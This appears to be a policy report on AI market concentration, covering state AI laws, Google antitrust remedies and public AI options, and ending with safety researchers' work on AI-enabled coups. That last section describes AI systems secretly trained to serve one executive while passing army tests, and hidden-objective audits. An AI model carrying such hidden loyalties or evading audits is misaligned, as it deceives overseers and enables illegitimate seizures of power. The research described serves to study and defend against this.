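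By November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override parts of state laws like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which wrote an early version of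 the "zero trust" agenda with AI Now, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

Most states kept pursuing AI regulation. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that some of the sponsors were Republicans. California and New York had passed laws in 2025 requiring developers of the most advanced models to plan against catastrophes such as a biological attack. Illinois legislators then voted almost unanimously for a similar bill that would also require developers to hire an independent auditor.

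Colorado, by contrast, weakened its 2024 law, the most ambitious in the country, after industry complaints about an "undue burden". In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice, which EPIC said removed many safety and testing requirements. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original law. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Justice Department had also sued, although the Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given no sign of carrying out its threat to take a state to court.

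Proposals in Congress now leave states somewhat more power to regulate AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan went further and called for a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), though the president can still veto a bill.

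The companies and their allies have lost the largest fight so far, over a federal ban on state AI laws. The claim that they can block rules could still be true, because the ban needed Congress to act, and industry influence is usually most effective at stopping Congress from acting. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that federal legislation was still stalled in September. Lobbying is only one possible explanation. The White House argues that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies in the race with China, and many legislators may agree. Some supporters of strong rules also rejected particular bills as too weak.

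The states' record suggests that the industry can delay and narrow regulation but can't reliably prevent it. In 2024 large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the biggest developers. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the governor opposing it, and he vetoed it, but California enacted a law on catastrophic risks a year later. The Associated Press found that states had retreated from broader measures, such as making developers liable for biased systems, in favour of more targeted ones.

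Influence over how people use AI is harder to measure. Brennan and colleagues note that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opened their technology to military uses they had once restricted. It is unclear whether the companies steered the government towards these uses or allowed them to win government money, and Brennan and colleagues describe both.

### Harms without a monopoly

The conclusion that harms will persist until somebody breaks the companies' control is harder to defend in particular cases. Suppose fifty small firms sell apps that turn photographs of real people into pornography, all built on a free open-weight model. None of them has market power or a lobbyist. Breaking up Google wouldn't affect them, and competition would make their apps cheaper. A ban would work better, and *Artificial Power* recommends one.

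Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, is a real example of a small firm with a large effect. Its contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency were worth almost $4 million, a trivial sum to Amazon. Yet government auditors cited by Brennan and colleagues found that more federal law enforcement agencies used Clearview between 2018 and 2022 than any other private company's system. Someone who considers corporate concentration the root problem could reply that larger companies helped defeat a federal privacy bill that would have restrained Clearview. That is plausible, but it makes their power one cause among several.

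Competition can also cause harm by rewarding haste. A monopolist that spends another month testing a model loses a month of extra sales, but a developer with four close rivals may lose customers for good, so it has more reason to cut testing short. In 2020, Omidyar Network warned that breaking up Facebook without a strong privacy law might start a "race to the bottom", with more companies competing to collect people's data. Brennan and colleagues themselves describe companies rushing out poorly tested products for fear of being left behind. They propose requiring testing before release, which would slow every developer equally, however many there were.

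Corporate concentration is least convincing as the root cause of government abuse. *Artificial Power* reports that immigration officials repeatedly adjusted a risk score used in detention decisions so that it would not recommend release for anyone. The data company Palantir profits from the immigration agency's work through a five-year contract worth $95.9 million, but if there were ten such companies, the agency would have more suppliers to choose from and might pay less. *Artificial Power* concedes that rights abuses were common in immigration enforcement before AI. Courts and legislatures need to restrain a government that wants to misuse AI, a conclusion that safety researchers worried about AI-enabled coups also reach, through different reasoning.

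The evidence on labour and the environment better supports the claim that concentration makes things worse. A company with market power can keep more of the savings from automation because it faces less competitive pressure to cut prices. Marciniak notes that a few very large buyers of electricity can influence how a region plans its grid while keeping the option of building elsewhere, which weakens local authorities' bargaining position. In London, data centres compete for scarce grid capacity with new housing, some of which has been delayed.

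But governments and unions have reduced such harms while leaving the companies intact. Ohio introduced special electricity tariffs so that data centres would bear more of the risk of building electricity infrastructure for them. Nurses at the American hospital group Kaiser Permanente stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how ill patients were. California restricted the productivity quotas that warehouses enforce by computer. Marciniak also compares studies of industrial robots in three countries. Robots reduced jobs and wages in the most exposed parts of the United States, left total local employment roughly unchanged in Germany, and were associated with rising employment in Japan. Differences in corporate concentration are unlikely to explain these results on their own.

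People who see corporate concentration as the root problem can answer that victories like these are small, and that companies will reverse them if they keep their power. This can happen, as it did in Colorado, but California's second attempt at a safety law shows that it isn't inevitable. It is still defensible to claim that concentration makes many harms worse and some remedies harder to win. That gives foundations a good reason to fund work on competition, but not to put it ahead of privacy law, trade unions or safety rules.

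### Why these groups distrust talk of superintelligence

AI companies say they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They say superintelligence, which would far exceed people, may follow. Some researchers fear that such systems could cause human extinction. Brennan and colleagues write that the people most vocal about this danger have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

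They give several reasons. Describing a product as powerful enough to end the world advertises it to investors and customers. It also supports the case for an American lead over China, which brings the companies subsidies. It makes engineers at the leading companies seem like the only people qualified to advise, and they complain that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes developed testing standards with Anthropic and the data company Scale AI. Finally, it draws politicians' attention away from people AI is already harming. Kamala Harris made a gentler version of this last point in 2023, when she called the existential threats profound but said that other threats "also feel existential" to those who suffer them.

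The fight over SB 1047 complicates this argument. The bill covered a narrow class of advanced models and grew out of the same concerns that supposedly help the industry, yet much of the industry fought it hard. Even Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded developer, opposed it at first and later gave it only hedged support. *Artificial Power* cites this as proof that the companies were never sincere about regulation. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but the fight also shows that people who took the danger seriously asked for something the companies didn't want, which makes it hard to call their fears a service to industry.

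The complaint about attention was stronger in 2023, when governments' main response to extreme risks was voluntary promises. By 2026 states were legislating on catastrophes, children's use of chatbots and employers' use of AI at the same time, so concern about one no longer seemed to crowd out the others. Whether a belief is useful to a company also has no bearing on whether it is true. Brennan and colleagues offer evidence on that question, including a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey predates a year and a half of advances, and it asked about one route to AGI, not about whether very capable AI would be dangerous.

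AI Now's fullest statement of this view dates from June 2025, and it is unclear whether the group still held it in late 2026. The two camps had certainly moved closer on practical policy, which did not require them to agree about superintelligence. *Artificial Power* had already asked for independent testing of advanced models and for keeping them out of nuclear facilities until they pass conventional safety engineering tests, and many safety researchers would support both. In the fight over state laws, privacy groups close to the anti-monopoly movement defended safety and testing requirements, while a safety group objected that Congress was offering too little in exchange for overriding the states.

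## The remedies proposed and what has come of them

Most of what these groups ask governments to do predates AI. "Stop Big Tech from Becoming Big AI", a joint plan by the Open Markets Institute and Mozilla, proposes using competition policy to keep AI open. Under such a policy, a government can block deals, sue monopolists, split companies up or make them serve rivals on equal terms. Under a public option, the government supplies some of the computing or models itself. The proposals vary a lot in what a government must prove before acting and how closely it must monitor the companies afterwards.

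### Blocking deals and suing monopolists

Merger review lets a government act before any harm occurs. The Clayton Act covers purchases of shares as well as whole companies, and antitrust agencies can ask a court to stop a deal. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors license. The FTC argued that Nvidia could use those designs to hold its competitors back, a harm known as foreclosure. The two companies dropped the deal in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out.

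Partnerships are harder to review, because a cloud company can gain influence over an AI developer without taking control of it. The European Union's merger rules apply only when a buyer gains "decisive influence" over another company, while Britain's apply at the lower threshold of "material influence." In September 2025 the Open Markets Institute's European office urged the European Commission to adopt stricter merger guidelines. The main objection to stricter review is that these partnerships also fund competition. If regulators had stopped Microsoft from investing in OpenAI in 2019, Google might have faced weaker rivals in large models. A regulator reviewing such a deal at the start can't know whether it will help competition more than it harms it.

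A monopolisation case under Section 2 of the Sherman Act concerns a company's past conduct. At present the law applies more readily to Nvidia than to any model developer. Nvidia's 86% share of AI accelerators is large enough for a court to infer monopoly power if barriers to entry are high, whereas Anthropic, the leading seller of model access to businesses, had only 32% of that market in April 2026. The government would still have to prove that Nvidia engaged in exclusionary conduct.

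The obvious drawback of these cases is the time they take. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The appeals court had still not scheduled oral argument when the department filed its main appeal brief, *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

### Separating cloud companies from models

Structural separation prohibits a company from owning businesses at two specified stages of production. Congress can impose it by statute, as it did in 1906 when it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. A court can also order a break-up after finding that a company violated the law. Separating cloud computing from model development would make Google choose between renting out its data centres and developing Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their own models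 and probably their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Separation is attractive because it removes the motive for foreclosure. A cloud company without its own model gains nothing by slowing down a customer's. Separation also needs less supervision than a list of rules. The Department of Justice used this argument in its advertising case against Google, warning that conduct rules alone would turn the court and the plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats" who would have to make Google act against its own interests for years.

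Separation, however, gives up the savings from integration. Suppose a month's computing costs $100 to provide, and every company adds 20% to its costs. A separate cloud company charges the developer $120, and the developer charges its customers $144. A company that does both and adds 20% once charges $120. Google's in-house chips are also among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's, and part of their value to Google comes from running its own models on them. Splitting cloud from models would also not change the positions of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which hold the most concentrated parts of the supply chain.

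The movement's latest break-up proposal, the Open Markets Institute's *Right of Way* (November 2026), calls for breaking up Waymo and Google Maps. Alphabet, Google's parent company, controls both the driverless taxi service and the map that many people consult before deciding how to travel. It could use the map to offer its own taxis first and show the bus, or a rival's car, further down the screen.

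Open Markets warns that unchecked robotaxi monopolies would threaten public transport, local democracy and people's freedom to move. A neo-Brandeisian would count all of these as harms, but a judge applying the consumer-welfare standard would have little basis for acting on a threat to local democracy. A court also can't break up a company for what it might do later, so without proof of a violation the proposed separation would need a new statute. Waymo's history complicates the case for separation too, because it began as a Google project in 2009 and for more than a decade consumed money that few independent start-ups could have raised.

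### Duties to treat rivals equally

A non-discrimination duty requires a company to serve its rivals on the same terms as its own business, without changing who owns the company. Railways and telephone companies have long had such duties. The European Commission's July 2026 order opening Android to rival AI services takes this approach. A similar rule for models might require OpenAI to answer requests from a competitor's application as quickly as requests from ChatGPT. A regulator could use Besanson and Celani's test to measure unexplained gaps in service.

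American courts are wary of these duties. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist usually has no obligation to help its competitors, partly because companies may invest less if they expect to share the results. The practical objection is that a company can obey each rule and still find new ways to favour itself, which the regulator will usually discover late.

### A public option for AI

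Omidyar Network's 2023 commitment paid for Economic Security Project Action and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator to develop public options. Natalie Foster, president of Economic Security Project Action, said in the announcement that inclusive AI would require "real competition in the market, including AI options that are publicly available". Under a public option, a legislature pays for a data centre or a model, puts a public body in charge and decides who may use it and at what price. A university laboratory that can't afford Amazon's rates could then train a model on public machines. A public option needs less legislation than the other proposals but much more money.

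Vanderbilt's *The National Security Case for Public AI* also argues for public AI on the grounds that a government shouldn't depend on a few private companies for technology it needs for defence. The paper combines public AI with utility-style rules for private developers.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, doubts that public and private AI are as separate as this assumes. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) points out that contractors run the government's national laboratories, and that they or their subcontractors have worked with companies such as IBM and HPE for decades. Private AI also relies heavily on open-source software such as PyTorch, which a neutral foundation manages and the government is free to help develop. Lockwood is right that public ownership wouldn't end dependence on industry. But a laboratory that buys its machines from HPE can decide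 who uses them, unlike a customer of Microsoft's cloud.

In notes on the Vanderbilt paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Lockwood also asks what would stop private developers from moving to countries without utility-style rules. Data centres need power and space, which several other countries have. The objection is fair for the regulatory half of the plan, but it doesn't apply to public data centres, which the government would have no reason to move abroad.

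Scale is a bigger problem. In 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource. Businesses worldwide now spend that much on cloud infrastructure in less than two days. Public funding on this scale can't pay to keep developing frontier models, but it could pay to run them. A public provider could download an open-weight model and offer it to schools, hospitals and small firms, although it would still have to buy chips from Nvidia or one of its few rivals.

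California has come closest to adopting the idea. Its 2025 law on catastrophic AI risks also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Economic Security Project's California arm co-sponsored the bill with two groups concerned about AI safety. The law is one of the clearest policy results for any organisation in Omidyar Network's AI programme, but the cluster depends on the legislature funding it.

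### Government stakes in AI companies

The government could also give the public a share of AI by buying or accepting stakes in AI companies. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the US government held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026. OpenAI has offered the government 5%, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that other AI companies do the same. Altman says the purpose is to let Americans share in AI's profits. A host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised the possibility that OpenAI also wants friends in government.

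Some on the left like the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a sovereign wealth fund (a state investment fund) that would hold shares in AI companies. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits.

The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) of 17 November called government stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable". The institute had objected to the Trump administration's earlier stakes in steel, rare earths and chips. In the same newsletter, Stienon (2025) accepted that those industries needed help, and listed cases in which the government had taken over private businesses, including the railways during the First World War. But the government's special share in US Steel gave it no way to hold the new Japanese owner to its investment promises. The government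 also took 10% of Intel, which had indicated that it would use the money to pay debts. The grants that this money replaced had required investment in American factories.

Stienon's larger worry was that the deals bypassed Congress, so a president could use the shares to reward or punish companies. Much the same worry applies to AI, since a president who held part of OpenAI on the public's behalf might press it to favour political allies. A 5% stake would also give ordinary citizens no say in how the company treats its workers or users.

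In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier expects a government with a large investment in AI companies to remove regulations and suppress competition for their benefit. If the Treasury held 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a privacy law that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury $5 billion, and legislators would hear about that loss whenever they discussed privacy. A public option gives the government the opposite incentive, because a public data centre gains users when private companies treat theirs badly.

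These objections are compatible with supporting other forms of public ownership. Sandeep Vaheesan, the legal director of the Open Markets Institute, wants more of the American electricity industry in public hands. Schneier opposes the Sanders fund but goes further on AI. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Full ownership would let the public decide what the models are for, which a small shareholding doesn't.

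### The advertising roadmap and the case against Google

Omidyar Network's 2020 paper on Google's advertising business is the best test of whether this kind of advocacy changes anything, because a government later brought the case it recommended. When someone opens a news site, software called an ad server offers the site's ad space to several exchanges. Each exchange collects bids from advertisers' buying tools, and the ad server picks a winner before the page loads. Google owned a leading product at every stage, including the DFP ad server, the AdX exchange and the AdWords buying tool, so it acted for both the seller and the buyer while also running the auction.

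On 18 May 2020 Omidyar Network published a "Roadmap for a Digital Advertising Monopolization Case Against Google". Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist who had been the Justice Department's senior antitrust economist, wrote it with David Dinielli, a former department lawyer then advising Omidyar Network. They argued that Google had used its position at each stage to exclude competitors, raise their costs and make buyers and sellers depend on its services. Google had built that position partly by acquiring independent companies.

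Their figures came from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had found that Google held 90% of the market for publishers' ad servers, 40–60% of exchanges and 50–70% of one kind of buying tool. Dinielli reasoned that Google probably behaved the same way in America. In *Antitrust Experts Raise New Concerns about Google's Digital Advertising Dominance* (2020), Omidyar Network asked the Justice Department to speed up a full investigation.

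The department sued in January 2023, and 17 states were eventually part of the case. A 15-day trial followed in September 2024. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and ad exchanges, and unlawfully tied the two products together. One of the policies at issue, Last Look, gave Google's exchange, AdX, access to the best competing bid before it made its own. If a rival exchange offered $2 and an advertiser on AdX was willing to pay $3, AdX could win for just over $2, and the publisher lost most of the extra dollar.

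Brinkema rejected part of the government's case. She dismissed the claim about advertisers' networks and held that Google's purchases of DoubleClick in 2008 and AdMeld in 2011 were lawful, according to National Law Review's *Judge Leans Away From Breakup During Closing Arguments* (2025).

In a two-page order of 2 September 2026, Brinkema rejected the government's proposals that Google sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later (PPC Land, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, 2026). Her full opinion remained sealed for about two weeks. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), she thought a break-up too complex and burdensome, agreed with Google that courts don't order sales in tying cases, and objected that the government had no buyer ready. She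 also wrote that AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of this kind of advertising, which made her more reluctant to disturb it.

What Google has to do instead is considerable:

- Publishers that use DFP no longer have to use AdX to reach AdWords advertisers.
- DFP must work with competing exchanges as it does with AdX, and share real-time auction data with them.
- AdWords may not steer bids to Google's own products unless advertisers' instructions about returns require it.
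- A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, where the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen.

Montoya, of the Open Markets Institute, calls these duties a good first step but thinks they will change little for Google's monopolies. She notes that Brinkema rejected most of the protections against retaliation and exempted DV360, the buying tool for large advertisers. Open Markets had filed a brief asking for a break-up, so its disappointment was to be expected. The head of PubMatic, an advertising company and Google competitor, believes the remedy opens both sides of the market for the first time in about 15 years. PubMatic gains from the order, but it also knows the business, so its optimism is evidence against the view that only a sale could help.

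The Justice Department praised the remedy in September but left itself room to appeal against the refusal of a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The European Commission may still go further. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own advertising services, and took the preliminary view that only selling part of the business would end Google's conflicts of interest (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). That December, more than 70 organisations and experts urged the Commission to reject the weaker remedies Google had offered, in a letter that Open Markets helped write.

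Only the people who brought the case could provide good evidence of how much of this goes back to the roadmap. An internal memo that took up the paper's theory would be strong evidence, as would an investigator's account of changing course after reading it, or an argument in the complaint that only Scott Morton and Dinielli had made before.

The paper came before the lawsuit, but that doesn't prove it influenced the case. Omidyar Network's own announcement described federal and state agencies as already "hard at work" in May 2020, and Texas led a group of states in suing Google over advertising that December. The similar market shares don't prove influence either, because anyone who measured the market would have found much the same. The roadmap put Google's share of British ad servers at 90%, and PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026)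 puts the American figure at 91%.

The officials who won the case also had political reasons of their own. When the Department of Justice celebrated the 2025 ruling, its antitrust chief, Abigail Slater, said Google's dominance let it "censor and even deplatform American voices", a complaint that Omidyar Network's announcement doesn't make. An economist familiar with the department had turned a foreign regulator's data into an American legal argument. That argument probably helped only modestly, perhaps by saving the department's lawyers some work. It is hard to believe that they would have ignored Google's advertising business without it.

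### How authorities have treated AI companies

Regulators have looked at most of the big AI partnerships and stopped none of those in the table, which also includes one acquisition by Nvidia.

| Deal | Authority | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | CMA | May 2024 | Outside its merger powers |
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA | September 2024 | Reviewed as a merger and cleared |
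| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA | September 2024 | Outside its merger powers |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA | November 2024 | Outside its merger powers |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | European Commission | December 2024 | Cleared without conditions |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA | March 2025 | Outside its merger powers |

Most of these results are weak evidence about competition. The CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI after deciding that there was no new merger to examine, because Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and had not since gained control. Regulators cleared a deal on its merits only in the Inflection and Run:ai cases. The Inflection inquiry was still useful to critics because the CMA decided that it could treat the deal as a merger, even though Microsoft had hired most of the start-up's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company.

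In the United States, the FTC studied cloud partnerships but took no position on whether they were legal, and the White House said in March 2026 that it saw no concentration problem in AI. European authorities have been more active on assistants than on investments. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google's search business a special status that lets the regulator impose conduct rules on it. The status covers the AI-written answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, and the Android order followed in July 2026.

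The American decision with the greatest effect on AI came from the Google search case. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Neither market includes chatbots, but they had begun to compete with search engines by the time Judge Amit Mehta considered remedies in 2025, and this affected his decision in two opposite ways.

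The prospect of competition from AI made Mehta more lenient about structural remedies, and was one reason he did not make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google may also still pay phone makers and browser companies for good placement. But the same prospect made the conduct rules broader. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and must give qualified competitors some of its search data. The court settled the exact terms in December 2025, including a one-year limit on agreements that make a Google product the default. The Justice Department said the ruling recognised the need to stop Google from "using the same anticompetitive tactics for its GenAI products", according to Digiday's *Angry and disappointed, if not surprised*.

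Barry Lynn, the head of Open Markets, said that making Google share data and give up exclusive contracts "does nothing" to restrain its monopoly. That seems too harsh where AI is concerned. A phone maker can install ChatGPT or Claude beside Gemini without breaking a contract with Google, and the court gave phone makers that freedom before Gemini had a monopoly. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports free markets, objects to this early intervention, arguing in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) that a court can't impose remedies on AI markets it never judged at trial.

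Google has asked an appeals court to overturn the entire search monopoly ruling, including the finding that it broke the law, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. The court may agree. The Justice Department and the states have also appealed. Until the court decides, the rules for Gemini are the most important step American antitrust law has taken on AI assistants. They stem from a lawsuit over search that the first Trump administration filed in 2020.

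The movement has had little success in getting companies broken up. Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at Open Markets, argued in June 2026 that renewed enforcement would matter only if courts ordered break-ups. Constantin counts three American antitrust cases that have produced mostly behavioural remedies rather than break-ups. Judges have accepted much of the argument about what Google did wrong but very few of the proposed remedies.

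### The case against acting early

Opponents of these remedies say that regulating a young market discourages the investment it needs. Most start-ups fail, so investors rely on a few very large successes, many of which come from sales to bigger companies. If investors think a start-up has a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion to Google, that chance is worth $100 million to them. If they expect regulators to block half of such sales, and see no other buyer, it is worth $50 million, and a $70 million investment no longer makes sense. Rules written early may also be out of date by the time they take effect.

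There is some evidence that regulation can have this effect. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied apps in Google's store after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, came into force. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. But that law applied to developers of every size, and a duty that applies only to Google or Nvidia wouldn't burden start-ups in the same way. Stricter merger control could burden them, since it closes off a way for founders and investors to sell.

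The AI industry's record doesn't suggest that investors are easily deterred. Cloud spending grew 55% in the year to late 2026, while Google was fighting two antitrust judgments and a European fine. Spending might have grown faster without them, but growth at that rate makes a severe deterrent effect unlikely. The weakness of the remedies may be part of the reason. Alphabet's shares jumped after Mehta's decision, which suggests that investors had feared something worse.

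Supporters of intervention answer that opening up a dominant company can increase investment by other companies. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly, the Bell System, settled an antitrust case by licensing its existing patents without charge. Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer (2020) found that this led to a lasting rise in innovation in other industries, but found no effect in telecommunications, where Bell could still exclude competitors. The result supports early action, but it also partly supports Hanley, because sharing patents helped only where Bell couldn't shut rivals out.

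The strength of the objection depends on the market and the remedy. Chip-making equipment is a long-established industry, and Amazon has rented out computing since 2006. Models and robotaxis are changing much faster, and a forced sale in either market would be hard to reverse if it proved a mistake. A six-year ban on exclusive contracts carries less risk.

Waiting to intervene can also be a mistake. The FTC allowed Google to buy DoubleClick in 2007, when the online advertising market was young. It took until 2025 for a court to find that Google had monopolised the market for publisher ad servers, where its product was DFP, short for DoubleClick for Publishers. In the same ruling, Brinkema held that the purchase itself was lawful, so even in hindsight the case for blocking it isn't certain.

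## What safety researchers mean by concentrated power

AI safety researchers also warn about concentrated power, but most of them mean something more extreme than a company with a large market share. They fear that AI could let a handful of people run a country, or even the world, without anyone else's cooperation. Rose Hadshar, who works at the research group Forethought, describes the danger in *New 80k problem profile* as AI enabling a small group to amass "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". The group could be the executives of an AI company, or a president and a few generals.

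Researchers disagree about much of the rest. According to Hadshar, some worry only about rule by one person or a very small group, while others worry about hundreds or thousands of people whose power nobody can check. Some expect a deliberate seizure of power, while others think economic forces could produce the same result without anyone planning it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, classifies power concentration as a "systemic" risk, meaning one that can arise without anyone intending it. It treats deliberate misuse as a separate category, which would be a better fit for a planned coup.

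Even so, the idea differs from corporate concentration on almost every point:

| | Corporate concentration | AI-enabled power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | A few large companies | A few people in a company, a government or an army |
| Over whom | Rivals, customers, workers and, through lobbying, legislators | Everyone else, including the group's own former staff |
| By what means | Control of inputs, investment, distribution and lobbying | AI that replaces soldiers, officials and employees |
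| How fast | Years or decades | Possibly months, though the economic routes are slower |
| Whether it can be reversed | Yes, through courts, new laws or new competitors | Perhaps never |

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* gives three reasons why such power might be permanent, in a profile written for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle major problems. People whose work nobody needs can't win anything by striking. AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. A group that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

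No company today comes close to this standard. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of world GDP. That figure overstates its share of the world economy, because much of the money goes to suppliers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, the remaining concern would be "moderate power concentration" of a kind seen before. This is roughly the kind of concentration that the anti-monopoly movement opposes.

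### How a coup with AI could work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar), published by Forethought in April 2025, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, and employees can talk to reporters. AI that outperformed the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and could also control robots, would make these people unnecessary. The report stresses that the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems available when it was published.

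A leader might first get AI that is openly loyal. Suppose a country fears war and rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority. Some of the robots will carry out an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

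AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive whose company has replaced its researchers with AI could tell those systems to train the next generation to serve the chief executive while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation would train the next in the same way, and eventually the company would sell a model to the army. The army might test it thoroughly and still miss the hidden loyalty, because by then the systems would be good at passing such tests.

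Researchers have already trained models with hidden aims, though in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover. They cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams that could examine the model's training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. This result is encouraging, but only if the company lets auditors see the data.

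The remaining danger is that a few people have capabilities that nobody else can use. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce one company could run in 2030 by dividing its likely computing power, about 10²³ operations a second, by estimates of what a human brain uses:

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies, and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

The range is enormous because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. The estimate also assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as people do. But even a million expert workers who never sleep would give a large advantage to an executive with sole control over them.

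A plotter might not need to control most of the army. Ten soldiers staged a successful coup in Ghana in 1981, and coups of this kind work because other forces decide not to intervene. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Whether robots would weaken that protection depends on how armies train them, which no one can learn by counting past coups. Davidson and colleagues argue carefully that the mechanisms are possible, but they acknowledge that they don't estimate how many leaders would want to use them.

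Their remedies fall under rules, enforcement and the spreading of control:

- AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties or get around security.
- Outside auditors should examine a model's training data, code and internal workings, and security should be strong enough to stop the company's own executives.
- Armies should buy AI from several developers, and no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup.
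- Developers should tell legislators, auditors and many of their own staff what their models can do and who is using them.

A determined leader could remove some of these protections. Davidson and colleagues answer that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity comes up, so even removable obstacles would prevent some attempts.

### Slower routes

A small group could also gain this kind of power without a coup. "The Intelligence Curse", by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares countries that would depend on AI with countries that live on oil. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a financial reason to keep them healthy and educated, while one that lives on oil revenue has less. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government could neglect its citizens without losing much income, but it would have to keep the companies happy. Elections would still give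 voters some leverage, though 80,000 Hours suggests that misinformation, lobbying and the speed of change could weaken it.

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, covers a wider set of outcomes than Hadshar's profile, which concerns cases where some people still rule. In the paper, people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. This process could leave some people in power or, in the extreme case, no human in charge.

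Hadshar adds two more possibilities. The first is that a company or country with a monopoly on the best AI grows faster than everyone else until it owns nearly everything. This seems the least likely of the routes, because Hadshar says the leader would have to begin with more than half of world GDP, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. The second is that people lose the ability to understand what is happening. An AI adviser slightly biased towards the company that built it could mislead millions of users, and the company might not have intended the bias.

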